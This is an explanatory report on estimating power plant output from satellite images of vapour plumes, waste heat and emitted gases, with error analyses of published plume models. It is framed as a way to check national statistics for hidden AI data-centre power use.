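# Estimating power plant output from satellites independently of national reporting

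## What a power plant shows to a satellite

Researchers can use satellite images and measurements to estimate how much electricity a power plant produces. A plant that burns fuel releases heat, gases and usually a great deal of water, and releases more of each as its output rises. Researchers developed the methods mainly to track greenhouse gas emissions, which many countries report late, in little detail or not at all. The same methods give an estimate of each plant's electricity output, and these estimates add up to a national total that can be compared with the country's published figures.

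A newer reason for wanting such a total comes from proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence. Most of them rely on controlling the specialised chips that AI developers use, and inspectors can only watch chips that they have found. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorted the proposed measures and concluded that finding undeclared computing sites is the part most likely to fail. Satellite images of the buildings reveal most sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), but only if nobody is trying to hide them. A hidden building still needs power, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggested monitoring energy use, either with measuring devices on the grid or with grid data obtained by espionage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggested watching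 power grids and off-grid generators. Satellites can monitor power without the utility's cooperation, which Koopmanschap and Barten point out is necessary for getting utility records.

This section uses one gigawatt (GW) as its example because that is roughly what the largest AI data centre campus tracked by the research group Epoch AI probably draws. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts that site, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at a site of this kind, and Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so the whole campus probably averages between 0.75 and 1 GW. One gigawatt running all year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A concealed site could in theory be about that large. Koopmanschap and Barten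 estimate that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner, and at the 1.3 kilowatts per chip that Scher and Thiergart's figures imply, a million chips would draw about 1.3 GW.

Even honest electricity statistics cannot separate data centres from other users on mixed commercial premises, according to AlphaGalileo's research news summary *Inconsistent Data Center Energy Estimates Spur New Statistical Governance Framework*. A state that wanted to hide a data centre's consumption could record it under an aluminium smelter or a paper mill, which also draw steady power day and night. Or it could omit the consumption and the matching generation from its figures, so that the totals still balance. Only the second method makes reported generation lower than actual generation, a gap that a satellite estimate might detect.

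### The energy balance of a coal unit

A coal plant burns powdered coal in a boiler to make steam, and the steam turns a turbine connected to a generator. A condenser then cools the spent steam back into water. The plant's efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that leaves as electricity. Global Energy Monitor, which catalogues the world's power plants, lists efficiencies in *Coal combustion efficiency* of 34.3% for ordinary (subcritical) plants, 38.5% for supercritical plants, which run at higher steam pressure and temperature, and 43.3% for ultra-supercritical plants.

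A 1 GW unit with an efficiency of 38% burns fuel at a rate of about 2.6 GW (1 ÷ 0.38) when running at full output. One gigawatt leaves as electricity, and the other 1.6 GW is waste heat, which the plant must release to air or water for as long as it runs.

Some of that heat goes up the chimney with the exhaust gas, but most passes through the condenser into cooling water. Where it goes next depends on the cooling system. Harris and Diehl (2019), in *Withdrawal and Consumption of Water by Thermoelectric Power Plants*, modelled the heat and water budgets of 1,122 American plants. Coal plants with cooling towers evaporated 0.40 gallons per kilowatt-hour, or about 1.5 tonnes of water per megawatt-hour (MWh). At that rate, the 1 GW unit would evaporate about 1,500 tonnes an hour. This takes roughly 1 GW of heat, so evaporation removes well over half the waste heat. Water vapour is invisible. The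 white cloud above a natural draft cooling tower, the large hyperbolic kind, consists of droplets that form when the warm, wet air meets cooler air.

A plant with once-through cooling has no such tower. It draws in river, lake or sea water, runs it through the condenser and returns it warmer. Harris and Diehl put withdrawals by coal plants using fresh water at 32 gallons per kilowatt-hour, or about 34 tonnes a second for a unit of this size. If 1.3 GW of the waste heat goes into that flow, the water comes out around 9 °C warmer. A thermal sensor may detect that warming, but there is no tower plume for an ordinary camera to record.

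Many coal plants have a second source of visible cloud, the chimney. Their scrubbers remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust with a wet spray, a process called wet flue gas desulfurization. The spray saturates the exhaust with water vapor, which condenses in the open air.

The carbon in the coal leaves as carbon dioxide (CO2). A tonne of a given coal produces a fixed amount, so the emission factor, the mass of gas per unit of electricity, depends almost entirely on the fuel and the plant's efficiency. The International Energy Agency's 2012 *HELE Coal-Fired Power Generation Roadmap* gives 740 grams per kilowatt-hour for a unit with 45% efficiency, which scales to 0.88 tonnes per MWh at 38%. Figures for bituminous coal in a US government explainer, *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour*, scale to 0.84 at the same efficiency. Most of the difference arises because Americans count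 the heat carried off by water vapour in the exhaust as part of the fuel's energy content, and Europeans usually don't. "38% efficient" is therefore ambiguous by about 5%. At a rounded 0.9 tonnes per MWh, the 1 GW unit emits about 900 tonnes of CO2 an hour at full output, or 7.9 million tonnes a year.

Nitrogen oxide emissions are less predictable than CO2 emissions. Nitrogen oxides form in the flame from nitrogen in the air and in the coal, mostly as nitric oxide, which turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO2) downwind. Satellites measure the NO2. The amount depends on the burners and on whether the plant cleans its exhaust with a catalyst. An operator can switch that equipment on or off and change the emission factor several-fold while generation stays the same. Operators can't change the CO2 emission factor to a similar degree without carbon capture, which the IEA roadmap says could bring emissions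 below 100 grams per kilowatt-hour.

A plant can produce these signals without delivering electricity. Harris and Diehl compared reported fuel use with reported generation and found that 241 of 1,061 non-nuclear US plants had months in which they burned fuel but delivered no net electricity. Many were keeping a turbine spinning in reserve. The comparison also showed implausibly high efficiencies in some months at 57 plants, so the data contain errors even in the United States, where plants file detailed returns.

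### From a signal to terawatt-hours

All the methods serve the same equation:

generation = capacity × capacity factor × hours

Capacity is the most electrical power the plant can produce. The capacity factor is its actual generation divided by what it would generate at full capacity over the same period. It ranges from 0 to 1. A 1 GW unit with a capacity factor of 1 generates 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh in a year. At 0.6, it generates 5.3 TWh.

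| Signal | Term it estimates | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour plume | Capacity factor | Capacity |
| Waste heat | Capacity factor, or output in MW | Capacity, or efficiency |
| NO2 | Output in MW (capacity × capacity factor) | NOx emission factor |
| CO2 | Output in MW (capacity × capacity factor) | CO2 emission factor |

*Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (Couture et al., 2024) is the clearest example of the plume method. Its models estimate from an image whether a plant is running and at what capacity factor. Multiplying the capacity factor by the plant's capacity gives generation, and multiplying generation by an emission factor gives CO2.

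Gas methods estimate a plant's output from its emissions, so they don't need a figure for its capacity. A satellite spectrometer measures light, and a calculation called a retrieval converts the measurement into a column, the total amount of a gas between the ground and the top of the atmosphere above one spot. Analysts use the columns in a plume and the wind speed to work out the mass emitted per hour, then divide by the emission factor: 900 tonnes an hour ÷ 0.9 tonnes per MWh = 1,000 MW. Any error in the emission factor directly affects the output estimate.

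An estimate of electricity output from waste heat depends considerably on the plant's efficiency. Suppose an analyst correctly measures 1.63 GW of waste heat at the example unit but does not know what type of plant it is. That heat implies 0.85 GW of electricity at 34.3% efficiency and 1.24 GW at 43.3%.

### Snapshots, random error and shared bias

A satellite takes at most one snapshot of a plant each time it passes over the site (an overpass). Couture and colleagues used Landsat 8, which returns every 16 days; the two Sentinel-2 satellites, which together return every 5 days; and the PlanetScope fleet of about 130 small satellites, which returns daily. Clouds spoil many of the images. CO2 measurements are far scarcer. The same paper cites a study that obtained twenty usable snapshots of fourteen plants in about four years.

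An annual total therefore requires estimating output in the hours between snapshots. Couture and colleagues combine single-image results into 30-day averages, then combine those into an annual figure. For plants with cooling towers, their typical error (root mean square error, or RMSE) in capacity factor was 0.20 to 0.22 for one image from the better satellites and mostly between 0.15 and 0.20 for 30-day averages. Averaging smooths out errors in individual images, but monthly output is also easier to guess because it varies less than hourly output.

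All three satellite systems pass in the morning, between about 7:30 and 11:30, so collecting more images doesn't correct errors caused by the time of day. If the coal plants on a grid with a lot of solar power all cut output once solar power comes in and run hard after sunset, estimates based on morning images will be too low for every plant.

A shared bias is an error in the same direction at many plants. Random errors differ from plant to plant and partly cancel in a sum, so for N similar plants the error of the total grows only with the square root of N, while the error from a shared bias grows with N. For plants outside the training data in the United States and Europe, Couture and colleagues report a typical error of 0.14 in the annual capacity factor, or 1.2 TWh for a 1 GW unit. If those errors are wholly random, the total for 25 such units is off by about 5 × 1.2 = 6 TWh. In Australia,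 though, the models underestimate the capacity factor by 0.12 on average. The same bias across 25 units would make the total 26 TWh too low, which is the output of 3 GW running at full power all year.

The bias in the Australian estimates probably arose because plants there ran harder than most of the plants in the training data, and the estimates leaned towards the output typical of those plants. Estimates for fifty Indian plants, none of them in the training data, were about as accurate as those for American plants, so estimates for a new country are not necessarily inaccurate. But researchers could measure the bias in Australia and India only because plants there report their generation. For a country that publishes no believable generation data, they would have to assume the bias.

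### What "independent" can mean

Estimates vary widely in how independent they are of national reporting. In the strictest case, the analyst uses no data from the target country. They find the plants in imagery, judge capacity from the size and number of boilers, turbine halls and towers, and take efficiencies and emission factors from similar plants abroad. The models still need training on reported generation from other countries.

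A looser version accepts the country's plant list, which gives each plant's location, capacity, fuel and cooling type, and the dates its units opened or closed. Couture and colleagues work this way, using an inventory they assembled with Global Energy Monitor. The risk of false entries seems tolerable for large plants, since a photograph can reveal a wrong location or a missing cooling tower. An understated capacity is harder to detect, and it lowers the generation estimate in proportion.

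Relying on emission factors also makes the estimates less independent of national reporting. The plume method uses these factors only in the last step, to convert electricity to CO2, so a false factor doesn't affect its estimate of generation. The NO2 and CO2 methods depend on them from the start.

An estimate loses the most independence when it uses the country's own fuel or generation statistics. Couture and colleagues built a deliberately crude baseline of this kind to test their models against. It computes the average capacity factor for each fuel from a country's annual generation and capacity, then assigns that average to every plant using the fuel. The resulting estimates add up to the national figure by construction, so they omit any generation the state left out, even though having a number for each site can make them look detailed.

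Most published datasets fall somewhere in between. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same coalition as the plume work, reviewed 20 global emissions datasets and found self-reported data in all of them. Fifteen are checked for accuracy mainly by comparison with other datasets. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the datasets share inputs. For instance, an error in the IEA's energy statistics carries over into two other widely used inventories, EDGAR and CEDS, which may then agree because they share the error.

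## Vapour plumes from cooling towers and chimneys

To estimate a plant's output from its plume, an analyst needs the plant's location, its capacity and photographs. But a camera records only the water that condenses into droplets, and how much condenses depends on the weather as well as on the plant's output.

Air at 30 °C can hold about 30 grams of water vapour per cubic metre, and air at 0 °C only about 5. On a cold day, the warm, wet air leaving a cooling tower mixes with air that can hold little more vapour, and the excess condenses into a thick white cloud. On a hot, dry day, the surrounding air takes up the vapour before much of it condenses. A plant running at constant output can therefore have a large plume in January and almost none in July.

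Plumes from chimneys with wet scrubbers are narrower and fainter than those from natural draft towers, so they disappear sooner as the air warms. Couture and colleagues note in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* that smoke is a poor indicator of output, because efficient plants and plants with pollution controls produce little smoke that satellites can see.

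### The first attempts

In October 2018, the financial think tank Carbon Tracker tried the idea on China's coal fleet, which had over 1,000 operating plants. Its analysts trained models on satellite images of American and European coal plants, which report their output promptly, and then applied them to the Chinese plants. The press release, *40% of China’s coal power stations are losing money*, gives the accuracy as 91% in the United States and 92% in the EU. These figures are hard to compare with later ones. In its summary, Carbon Tracker calls them "average precision" and says the method works when capacity factors are "aggregated at local levels", so they are probably a poor guide to the error at a single plant.

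For China, the models put the fleet's capacity factor below 0.5. According to Quartz's *Satellite images show coal power plants are likely to be bad business*, the estimates for past years were slightly above the government's figures. The difference is a small model error if those figures can be trusted, but otherwise it could equally be unreported generation, and the study could not tell the two apart.

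In 2019 Google's charitable arm gave two non-profits, WattTime and TransitionZero, a grant to monitor power plants from space where no public data existed, according to WattTime's *Climate TRACE*. Couture, O'Connor and colleagues published the first results in 2020, in *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet*. They tried only to tell from one image whether a plant was on or off. They scored their models by mean average precision, which measures how well a model separates "on" images from "off" ones. A perfect model scores 1, and one that has learned nothing scores about 0.5. Their best model scored 0.81 for plants with cooling towers. The best score was 0.63 for plants with once-through cooling, where the only signs are warm water and a little smoke.

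TransitionZero's *Turning the Supertanker* (2021) covered China again, but only the easiest targets, plants of at least 1 GW with natural draft towers. The average error was 14% per plant in the EU, the United States and Australia, and 11% per Chinese province when compared with government data. If plant errors of 14% were independent, the error in the total for ten plants would be about 4%. The provincial error may have been higher because some provinces had only a few such plants, because plants in the same province shared an error, or because the official breakdown by province was wrong.

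### From photograph to capacity factor

The 2024 paper describes a complete system, from plant list to annual generation. Couture and colleagues first checked by hand on OpenStreetMap, a free public map, that a power plant stood at each set of listed coordinates and that visible features such as coal piles and cooling equipment matched the listing. They then marked each natural draft tower and each chimney that had a wet scrubber.

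The models use only small patches of the image around those marks. In the 2020 workshop paper, switching from a view of the whole site to patches around the towers and chimneys raised one neural network's score from 0.68 to 0.81.

The images come from the PlanetScope, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites, whose pixels are about 3, 10 and 30 metres wide on the ground, respectively. A large cooling tower is roughly 100 metres across at the base, so it spans about 30 PlanetScope pixels but only three Landsat pixels.

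To train a model, Couture and colleagues also needed each plant's true output when the satellite passed. The United States, most of Europe and Australia publish generation for individual plants every hour or more often. The researchers paired each image with a generation record from the preceding hour and divided that generation by the plant's capacity to get the capacity factor, the model's target. They counted a plant as "on" if its capacity factor was above 0.05.

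In a couple of hundred images, a plume was plainly visible although the plant had reported zero generation. The researchers attributed this mostly to the time gap between the record and the image, or to reporting errors, and discarded the images. That was sensible for training, but someone looking for concealed generation would want to keep those images and find out what had happened.

They also restricted the training plants:

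- Capacity had to be at least 500 MW, and at least half of it coal.
- For the tower models, natural draft towers had to provide at least 70% of the cooling.
- For the chimney models, all the coal capacity had to have wet scrubbers.

Images with more than 20% cloud over the plant were also excluded. A stricter limit would have removed many of the best images, because cloud-detection software often misclassifies a large plume as cloud.

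For chimneys, the researchers also excluded images based on the weather. They dropped those taken at 14 °C or above if the relative humidity was 26% or less, at 24 °C or above if it was 36% or less, and at 32 °C or above at any humidity. They found these limits by looking at when plumes vanished. They set no such limits for cooling towers because their plumes are large.

This left 74 plants with natural draft towers (45 in Europe, 22 in the United States and 7 in Australia) and 99 with wet scrubbers (74 in the United States and 25 in Europe). The tower models were trained on about 76,000 images and the chimney models on about 96,000.

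One of the two kinds of model Couture and colleagues used was gradient-boosted decision trees, which are sets of yes/no rules added one after another, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. These models work from summary numbers: the average brightness of a patch in each colour band, how much the brightness varies, and how bright the brightest parts are. A white roof next to a tower could look like a plume in these numbers, so the researchers took 32 random images of the same plant, found the median value of every pixel, and subtracted this background from the image, which removes the roof and leaves the plume.

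The second kind, convolutional neural networks, works directly on the pixels. The researchers took networks already trained on other aerial and satellite images, including one trained to recognise clouds, and trained them further on plumes. Where a plant has several towers, the network also learns how much weight to give each one.

The researchers sorted the plants into four groups by location, keeping near neighbours together. They trained on two groups, adjusted the settings on the third, tested on the fourth, and then rotated the groups. Every score for one of these plants therefore comes from a model built without data from that plant.

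### From snapshots to a year

The image models produce snapshot estimates for each plant at irregular intervals. A linear regression then estimates the plant's average capacity factor over the past 30 days from summaries of these snapshots, such as the average estimated capacity factor or the share of images in which the plant appears to be running. The summaries cover the last 30, 60 and 180 days, and up to 365 days for chimneys, which have fewer usable images.

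One of the summaries gives more weight to clear images. If p is the model's score for "on", between 0 and 1, the weight is

2 × |p − 0.5|

so an image that could be either (p = 0.5) counts for nothing, and one that is certainly on or certainly off counts in full. There are 162 inputs for towers and 324 for chimneys, and the regression carries a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero.

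If a plant has no usable images in one of these periods, the system fills the gap with the average for the training plants. A plant that goes long enough without usable images therefore gets an estimate close to that of a typical American or European plant.

Many plants have both towers and scrubbers. For these, the estimate is

capacity factor = (2 × tower estimate + chimney estimate) ÷ 3

The tower estimate gets twice the weight of the chimney estimate, so a tower estimate of 0.7 and a chimney estimate of 0.4 combine to 0.6. This weighting seems about right. If the two errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, which gives a ratio of 1.7 to 1 for the 30-day errors below. Averaging the 30-day estimates over a year gives the annual capacity factor, which is used to calculate generation.

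Bełchatów in Poland, the largest coal plant in Europe, has both kinds of plume and is the worked example in Climate TRACE's *Bełchatów Power Station* (2024). Its 30-day capacity factor stayed above 0.45 from 2019 to 2022, and the tower model tracked reported output more than twice as well as the chimney model. According to the same page, Climate TRACE blends the plume estimates with average capacity factors from country-level data before publishing them, which makes them less independent. Anyone looking for generation that a government left out would want the unblended estimates.

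### How large the errors are

Capacity factors estimated from a single PlanetScope or Sentinel-2 image had an RMSE of 0.20 to 0.22 for cooling towers and 0.26 to 0.30 for chimneys. Landsat was a little worse for cooling towers, at 0.24 to 0.27. Guessing the average capacity factor every time would give an RMSE of 0.34, so an analyst can learn rather little about how hard a plant is running from a single image of its chimney plume.

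It is easier to tell whether a plant is running than to estimate how much power it is producing. With images from the two better satellites, the models scored 0.93 to 0.96 for cooling towers and 0.84 to 0.90 for chimneys, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For 42 plants with cooling towers that were not in the training set, the score fell to between 0.74 and 0.78.

Over 30 days, the error was 0.149 for the training plants with cooling towers and 0.196 for those with scrubbers. For plants outside the training set, it was 0.199 for 104 with cooling towers, including smaller plants and plants with mixed cooling, and 0.323 for the only four with scrubbers and public data.

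Averaging many images removes only part of the error in a plant's estimated output. For one set of plants, Couture and colleagues had an average of 836 observations per plant over four years, or about 17 a month. If the errors in single images were independent, averaging 17 of them would reduce an error of 0.21 to 0.05, and averaging a year's images would nearly eliminate it. But the annual errors for the American and European training plants were 0.17 and 0.12, respectively. Most of the error must therefore be specific to each plant and persist over time. Something about the plant's towers, its climate or its entry in the plant list makes the estimate too high or too low month after month, and more satellites wouldn't fix that.

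Couture and colleagues' annual results by region cover 2019 to 2022. A negative bias means the estimates were too low on average.

| Plants tested | Number | RMSE, capacity factor | Bias, capacity factor | RMSE, TWh a year | Bias, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, training | 78 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 1.68 | +0.06 |
| US, outside | 6 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 2.92 | −0.66 |
| Europe, training | 59 | 0.12 | +0.04 | 1.38 | +0.35 |
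| Europe, outside | 27 | 0.14 | +0.02 | 1.39 | −0.55 |
| Australia, training | 7 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 2.05 | −1.46 |
| Australia, outside | 1 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 1.12 | −0.49 |
| India, outside | 50 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 2.12 | −1.38 |
| Türkiye, outside | 8 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 2.08 | −0.94 |

The annual error in capacity factor ranges from 0.12 to 0.24, excluding the single outside plant in Australia. Across all 236 plants in 17 countries, the typical error is 1.75 TWh a year, equivalent to 0.2 GW of average output.

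If one plant generated an extra gigawatt all year without reporting it, the discrepancy would be 8.76 TWh, five times the typical error. That should be detectable if the plant has the right kind of cooling tower and the estimate reflects the whole increase.

Couture and colleagues compared their plume models' estimates with a crude baseline of national averages. The models reduced the typical error from 2.58 to 2.12 TWh in India, and from 2.99 to 1.68 TWh for the American plants used in training. They did no better than the baseline for Australia or for the European plants outside the training set. Unlike the baseline, however, the plume models don't require credible national statistics.

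### Plants without a visible plume

The most common error is mistaking a running plant for an idle one. The models in the 2020 workshop paper often did this in hot or dry weather. The 2024 system prevents the worst of these errors at chimneys by discarding images taken outside set weather limits, but this leaves fewer images for the estimate. In a country where the temperature passes 32 °C for months, the chimney model has almost no usable images in that season, which may well be when air conditioning pushes output to its peak.

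Couture and colleagues warn that even with images that pass the limits, the models may underestimate output in hotter and drier regions, where plumes are smaller at any given output. Wind also stretches plumes, but the models leave it out because it made no significant difference to their performance. This may be because the researchers lacked precise wind data for each plant.

Operators can also switch scrubbers off. A plant must cool its steam to run, but it can burn coal without cleaning its exhaust. The chimney models rely on the scrubber always running, so a plant with its scrubber off looks idle. The researchers removed training plants that repeatedly ran with their scrubbers off. Among other plants, they flagged those where neither the models nor a person checking 100 random images ever found a chimney plume, and those whose towers were steaming while the chimney had no visible plume.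 They probably missed plants that run their scrubbers only some of the time. A state could hide generation by switching off scrubbers at plants without cooling towers, but this would release a lot of sulfur dioxide, which satellites can also measure.

The tower method does not work for plants with dry cooling. These plants, mostly in arid places, cool their steam with air in something like a giant car radiator, and evaporate no water. The analyst can leave them out if the plant list records their cooling type correctly, but if it wrongly lists a plant as wet-cooled, the model classifies that plant as off because it has no plume. Dry scrubbers cause the same problem for chimney plumes.

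Towers with fans (mechanical draft towers) also evaporate water, but the plume can disperse quickly, and the 2020 workshop paper identified them as a common source of error. The 2024 system has models only for natural draft towers and wet scrubbers. That limits it to 1,042 plants, about 3% of the world's total, although those plants produce roughly 32% of the CO2 from power plants that burn fuel.

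### Morning images

The images were taken at around 11 a.m. local time on average. The 30-day regression partly corrects for this because it is fitted to relate mid-morning snapshots to the monthly average. But 93% of the training plants are in the United States and Europe, so the correction reflects the daily pattern of those grids.

Suppose coal plants in the training countries run about as hard at 11 a.m. as they do over the whole day, while those in a country with a lot of solar power have an average capacity factor of 0.7 over the day but drop to 0.5 by late morning. Even with perfect readings of every image, the system would estimate the second country's daily average as 0.5 and underestimate a 1 GW plant's output by 1.75 TWh a year. This equals the typical error for a single plant, but it would be a bias shared by the country's coal plants.

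The error in the estimate would also change over time. As the country added solar panels, its coal plants would cut back further in the late morning, and the estimate would fall faster than real generation did. An analyst could mistake that for a real decline in coal power, or miss new demand that the plants met at night.

The remedy is to observe at other hours. In 2020 the researchers were experimenting with radar satellites, which work in the dark, and with China's Gaofen satellites, but the 2024 system still relied on the same morning images.

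### Why hard-running plants look less busy

Couture and colleagues report that their models struggle with high capacity factors and favour predictions in the middle of the range. A model trained to minimise squared error will do this whenever its evidence is weak, because a guess near the average is seldom badly wrong. For a well-calibrated model, the expected estimate is roughly

estimate = average + R² × (true value − average)

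where R² is the share of the variation that the model explains. The 30-day results for the training plants allow a rough calculation of R². Always guessing the average gives an error of 0.272 for towers, and the model's error is 0.149, so R² is 1 − (0.149 ÷ 0.272)², or about 0.70. For chimneys it is about 0.47.

The training plants with cooling towers average 0.44, so a tower plant running at 0.8 would get an estimate of about 0.44 + 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.69, which is 0.11 too low. The training plants with scrubbers average 0.47, so a scrubber plant running at 0.8 would get about 0.63.

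The average underestimate of 0.12 in Australia fits this pattern if plants there run at around 0.8.

Three Turkish plants with scrubbers provided a harder test of the chimney models. Their capacity factors averaged about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the American plants and 0.4 for the European plants used to train the models. Estimates from single images were too low by 0.30 to 0.41, about as inaccurate as ignoring the image and guessing the training average. The researchers attribute the errors to the difference in capacity factors, but plumes that were often invisible would produce much the same errors, and three plants are too few to tell which explanation is right.

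A large AI data centre draws power day and night, so a plant that supplies one would tend to run at a steady, high capacity factor, which these models underestimate. They would also underestimate the increase when a plant takes on such a load. If a plant with cooling towers raised its capacity factor from 0.6 to 0.9 to serve a hidden load, the expected estimate would rise by only about 0.21, or by about 0.14 if the plant had just a scrubber plume.

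Much of the error is specific to each plant and persists over time, so it should partly cancel when an analyst compares a plant with its own past. A sudden increase in output may therefore be easier to detect than the error in absolute estimates would suggest. The published tests compare levels rather than changes, so nobody can yet quantify this advantage.

### India

India is the best test of how well the method works in a country it wasn't trained on. It contributed no training data because it publishes daily generation figures, and training the image models requires hourly ones. It is also hot for much of the year. Yet Couture and colleagues did about as well on its 50 plants as on American ones, with an average bias in capacity factor of only −0.03.

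The result is less reassuring in terawatt-hours. The estimates for the same 50 plants were too low by an average of 1.38 TWh each, or 69 TWh a year in total, equivalent to 7.9 GW running all year. A capacity factor bias of 0.03 would produce an error of 1.38 TWh only at a plant of about 5 GW, several times the typical size. Both averages can be right if the large plants have the largest underestimates. A likely reason is that large plants run at higher capacity factors than small ones, so the pull towards the middle lowers the estimates for the plants that generate most of the electricity. A simple average over plants does not show this, because it counts a 200 MW plant as much as a 4 GW one.

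Generation is also underestimated for the other groups of plants outside the training set. In Türkiye, the average bias in capacity factor is zero, but the generation estimates are on average 0.94 TWh too low. In Europe and the United States, capacity factor is slightly overestimated, yet generation is still underestimated. Some of these groups are small, and the margin of error for the American and Turkish plants includes zero, but the bias in generation is negative in all five groups. Weighted by the number of plants, the average estimate is about 1.0 TWh too low for the 92 outside plants and 0.1 TWh too high for the 144 training plants.

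Checks against reported emissions can miss an underestimate of generation. Couture and colleagues found that their CO2 estimates were slightly too high for 24 Indian plants with public emissions data, even though their generation estimates were too low across the 50 plants. This may be because the two sets of plants differ, but an emission factor that is too high could also offset an underestimate of generation.

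A concealed load would show up as satellite-estimated generation above the reported figure, so a method that underestimates generation makes one harder to detect. If India's government had left several gigawatts of output from those 50 plants out of its statistics, the uncorrected plume estimates would still have been below the official total.

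## Waste heat in thermal images

A plant that cools itself with a lake, a river or the sea has no tower plume, but it still releases waste heat into the water. Satellites with thermal cameras can photograph the warm water by day or night when clouds don't block the view.

### From radiance to megawatts

A thermal sensor measures radiance, here the infrared light that every surface emits according to its temperature. Analysts convert this into a surface temperature with a calculation called a retrieval. The retrieval has to correct for the surface, which emits slightly less than a perfect emitter would, and for the air, which absorbs some of the light and adds some of its own. Ha, Jeong and Koh (2024), in *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery*, compared four retrievals for the Landsat 8 and 9 satellites. The simplest makes neither correction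 and can be wrong by 6 °C. The best has an error of about 1.1 °C. It estimates the effect of water vapour by comparing two neighbouring infrared bands that the vapour absorbs to different degrees.

The next step is to work out how much heat the water is losing. Warm water loses heat by evaporation, by convection into the air and by radiation, at a rate that depends on the water temperature, air temperature, humidity and wind. A lake also absorbs sunlight and has to release that heat too, so the analyst needs only the extra loss, compared with the same lake without a power plant. Then:

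waste heat = extra heat loss per square metre × area

electricity = waste heat × efficiency ÷ (1 − efficiency)

Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas with two 1,200 MW reactors, is a convenient example because it has its own cooling lake. *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery* (Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues) reports that the plant discharges about 4,500 MW of waste heat into 13.3 km² of water. That is about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²). Water at 30 °C in a wind of 3 metres per second loses about 37 W/m² more for each degree of warming, two thirds of it through evaporation, according to a formula that engineers commonly use for cooling ponds. The lake would therefore be about 9 °C warmer on average than without the plant.

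An analyst who measured those 9 °C could run the calculation the other way. Nine degrees implies 340 W/m², which implies 4,500 MW of waste heat, and at the plant's efficiency of 35% that implies 2,400 MW of electricity. Each input adds some error:

| Input | Error assumed | Resulting error in electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 3 m/s assumed, 4 m/s true | 17% |
| Surface temperature | 1.1 °C | 12% |
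| Relative humidity, air at 27 °C | 10 percentage points | 11% |
| Plant efficiency | 1 percentage point | 4% |

If the errors are independent, they combine to about 24%, or nearly 0.6 GW at this plant. Averaging many images reduces errors in wind speed, which vary from one image to the next, but not an error in the assumed efficiency or the error of a retrieval that is always too warm in humid air. Comparing the lake with an unheated lake nearby would remove much of the error from temperature and humidity, since both lakes would share it.

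Efficiency matters less for nuclear plants than for coal plants, because nuclear plants are all about equally efficient. At a coal plant, the analyst also has to allow for heat that leaves through the chimney rather than the cooling water.

A lake's temperature also responds slowly to changes in the plant's output. If the warm layer is 3 metres deep, it takes about four days to lose most of its extra heat, so its temperature reflects the plant's average output over several days. This helps in estimating annual generation because it smooths out most of the daily cycle, which can bias estimates from morning images of vapour plumes. However, it also means the analyst can't date a change in output precisely.

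### The Multispectral Thermal Imager

The US Department of Energy funded a demonstration satellite, the Multispectral Thermal Imager, partly to find out what such images could reveal about the cooling systems of power plants. It took images in 15 wavelength bands, with pixels 5 metres wide in visible light and 20 metres wide in the thermal infrared. Garrett, in *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*, lists the five plants where Savannah River National Laboratory took measurements on the ground to check the images:

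- Pilgrim, which discharged into the Atlantic
- Comanche Peak, with its cooling lake
- Turkey Point in Florida, with a network of cooling canals
- H. B. Robinson in South Carolina, where a long canal carries the warm water to the far end of a lake
- Vogtle in Georgia, with natural draft cooling towers

After about two years, the laboratory had between 10 and 33 clear, high-quality images for these sites. Even 33 images is only one every three weeks, so the laboratory needed a way to work out what happened between images.

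A hydrodynamic simulation divides the water into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how the discharge, the wind and the buoyancy of warm water move heat through it. At Pilgrim, satellite images showed the warm plume heading straight out to sea on one occasion and drifting along the shore past the plant's water intake on another. The simulation produced a matching map for each case. Because a plume can look quite different on two days without any change in the plant's output, an analyst estimating power can run the simulation with several rates of waste heat, using the actual weather, and see which rate best reproduces the image.

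Garrett compares temperature maps and does not convert them into megawatts, so the paper gives no error for plant output. The laboratory calibrated the images using water temperatures it measured on site with the operators' permission. An analyst studying a country that publishes nothing would not have those measurements.

### Heat loss from the texture of the water

Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need accurate temperatures. As water loses heat at the surface, the cooled water sinks and warmer water rises, producing a pattern of small warm and cool cells. Faster heat loss makes the contrast between the cells stronger. Other researchers had found in a metre-long laboratory tank that the heat loss was proportional to the standard deviation of the surface temperature, a measure of how much the temperature varies from place to place.

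Garrett and colleagues tested this on the lakes at Robinson and Comanche Peak. They filtered out camera noise and large-scale temperature differences, calculated the standard deviation in each image, and compared it with the heat loss they calculated from nearby floating weather instruments. Wind breaks up the larger cells, so they also corrected for wind speed. At Robinson, the correction raised R² (the share of the variation explained) from 0.34 to 0.79. R² was lower at Comanche Peak, at 0.59, probably because stronger winds caused breaking waves. Across more than a thousand images of the two lakes, it was 0.70. At that R², the typical error is still 55% of what it would be if the analyst guessed the average heat loss every time.

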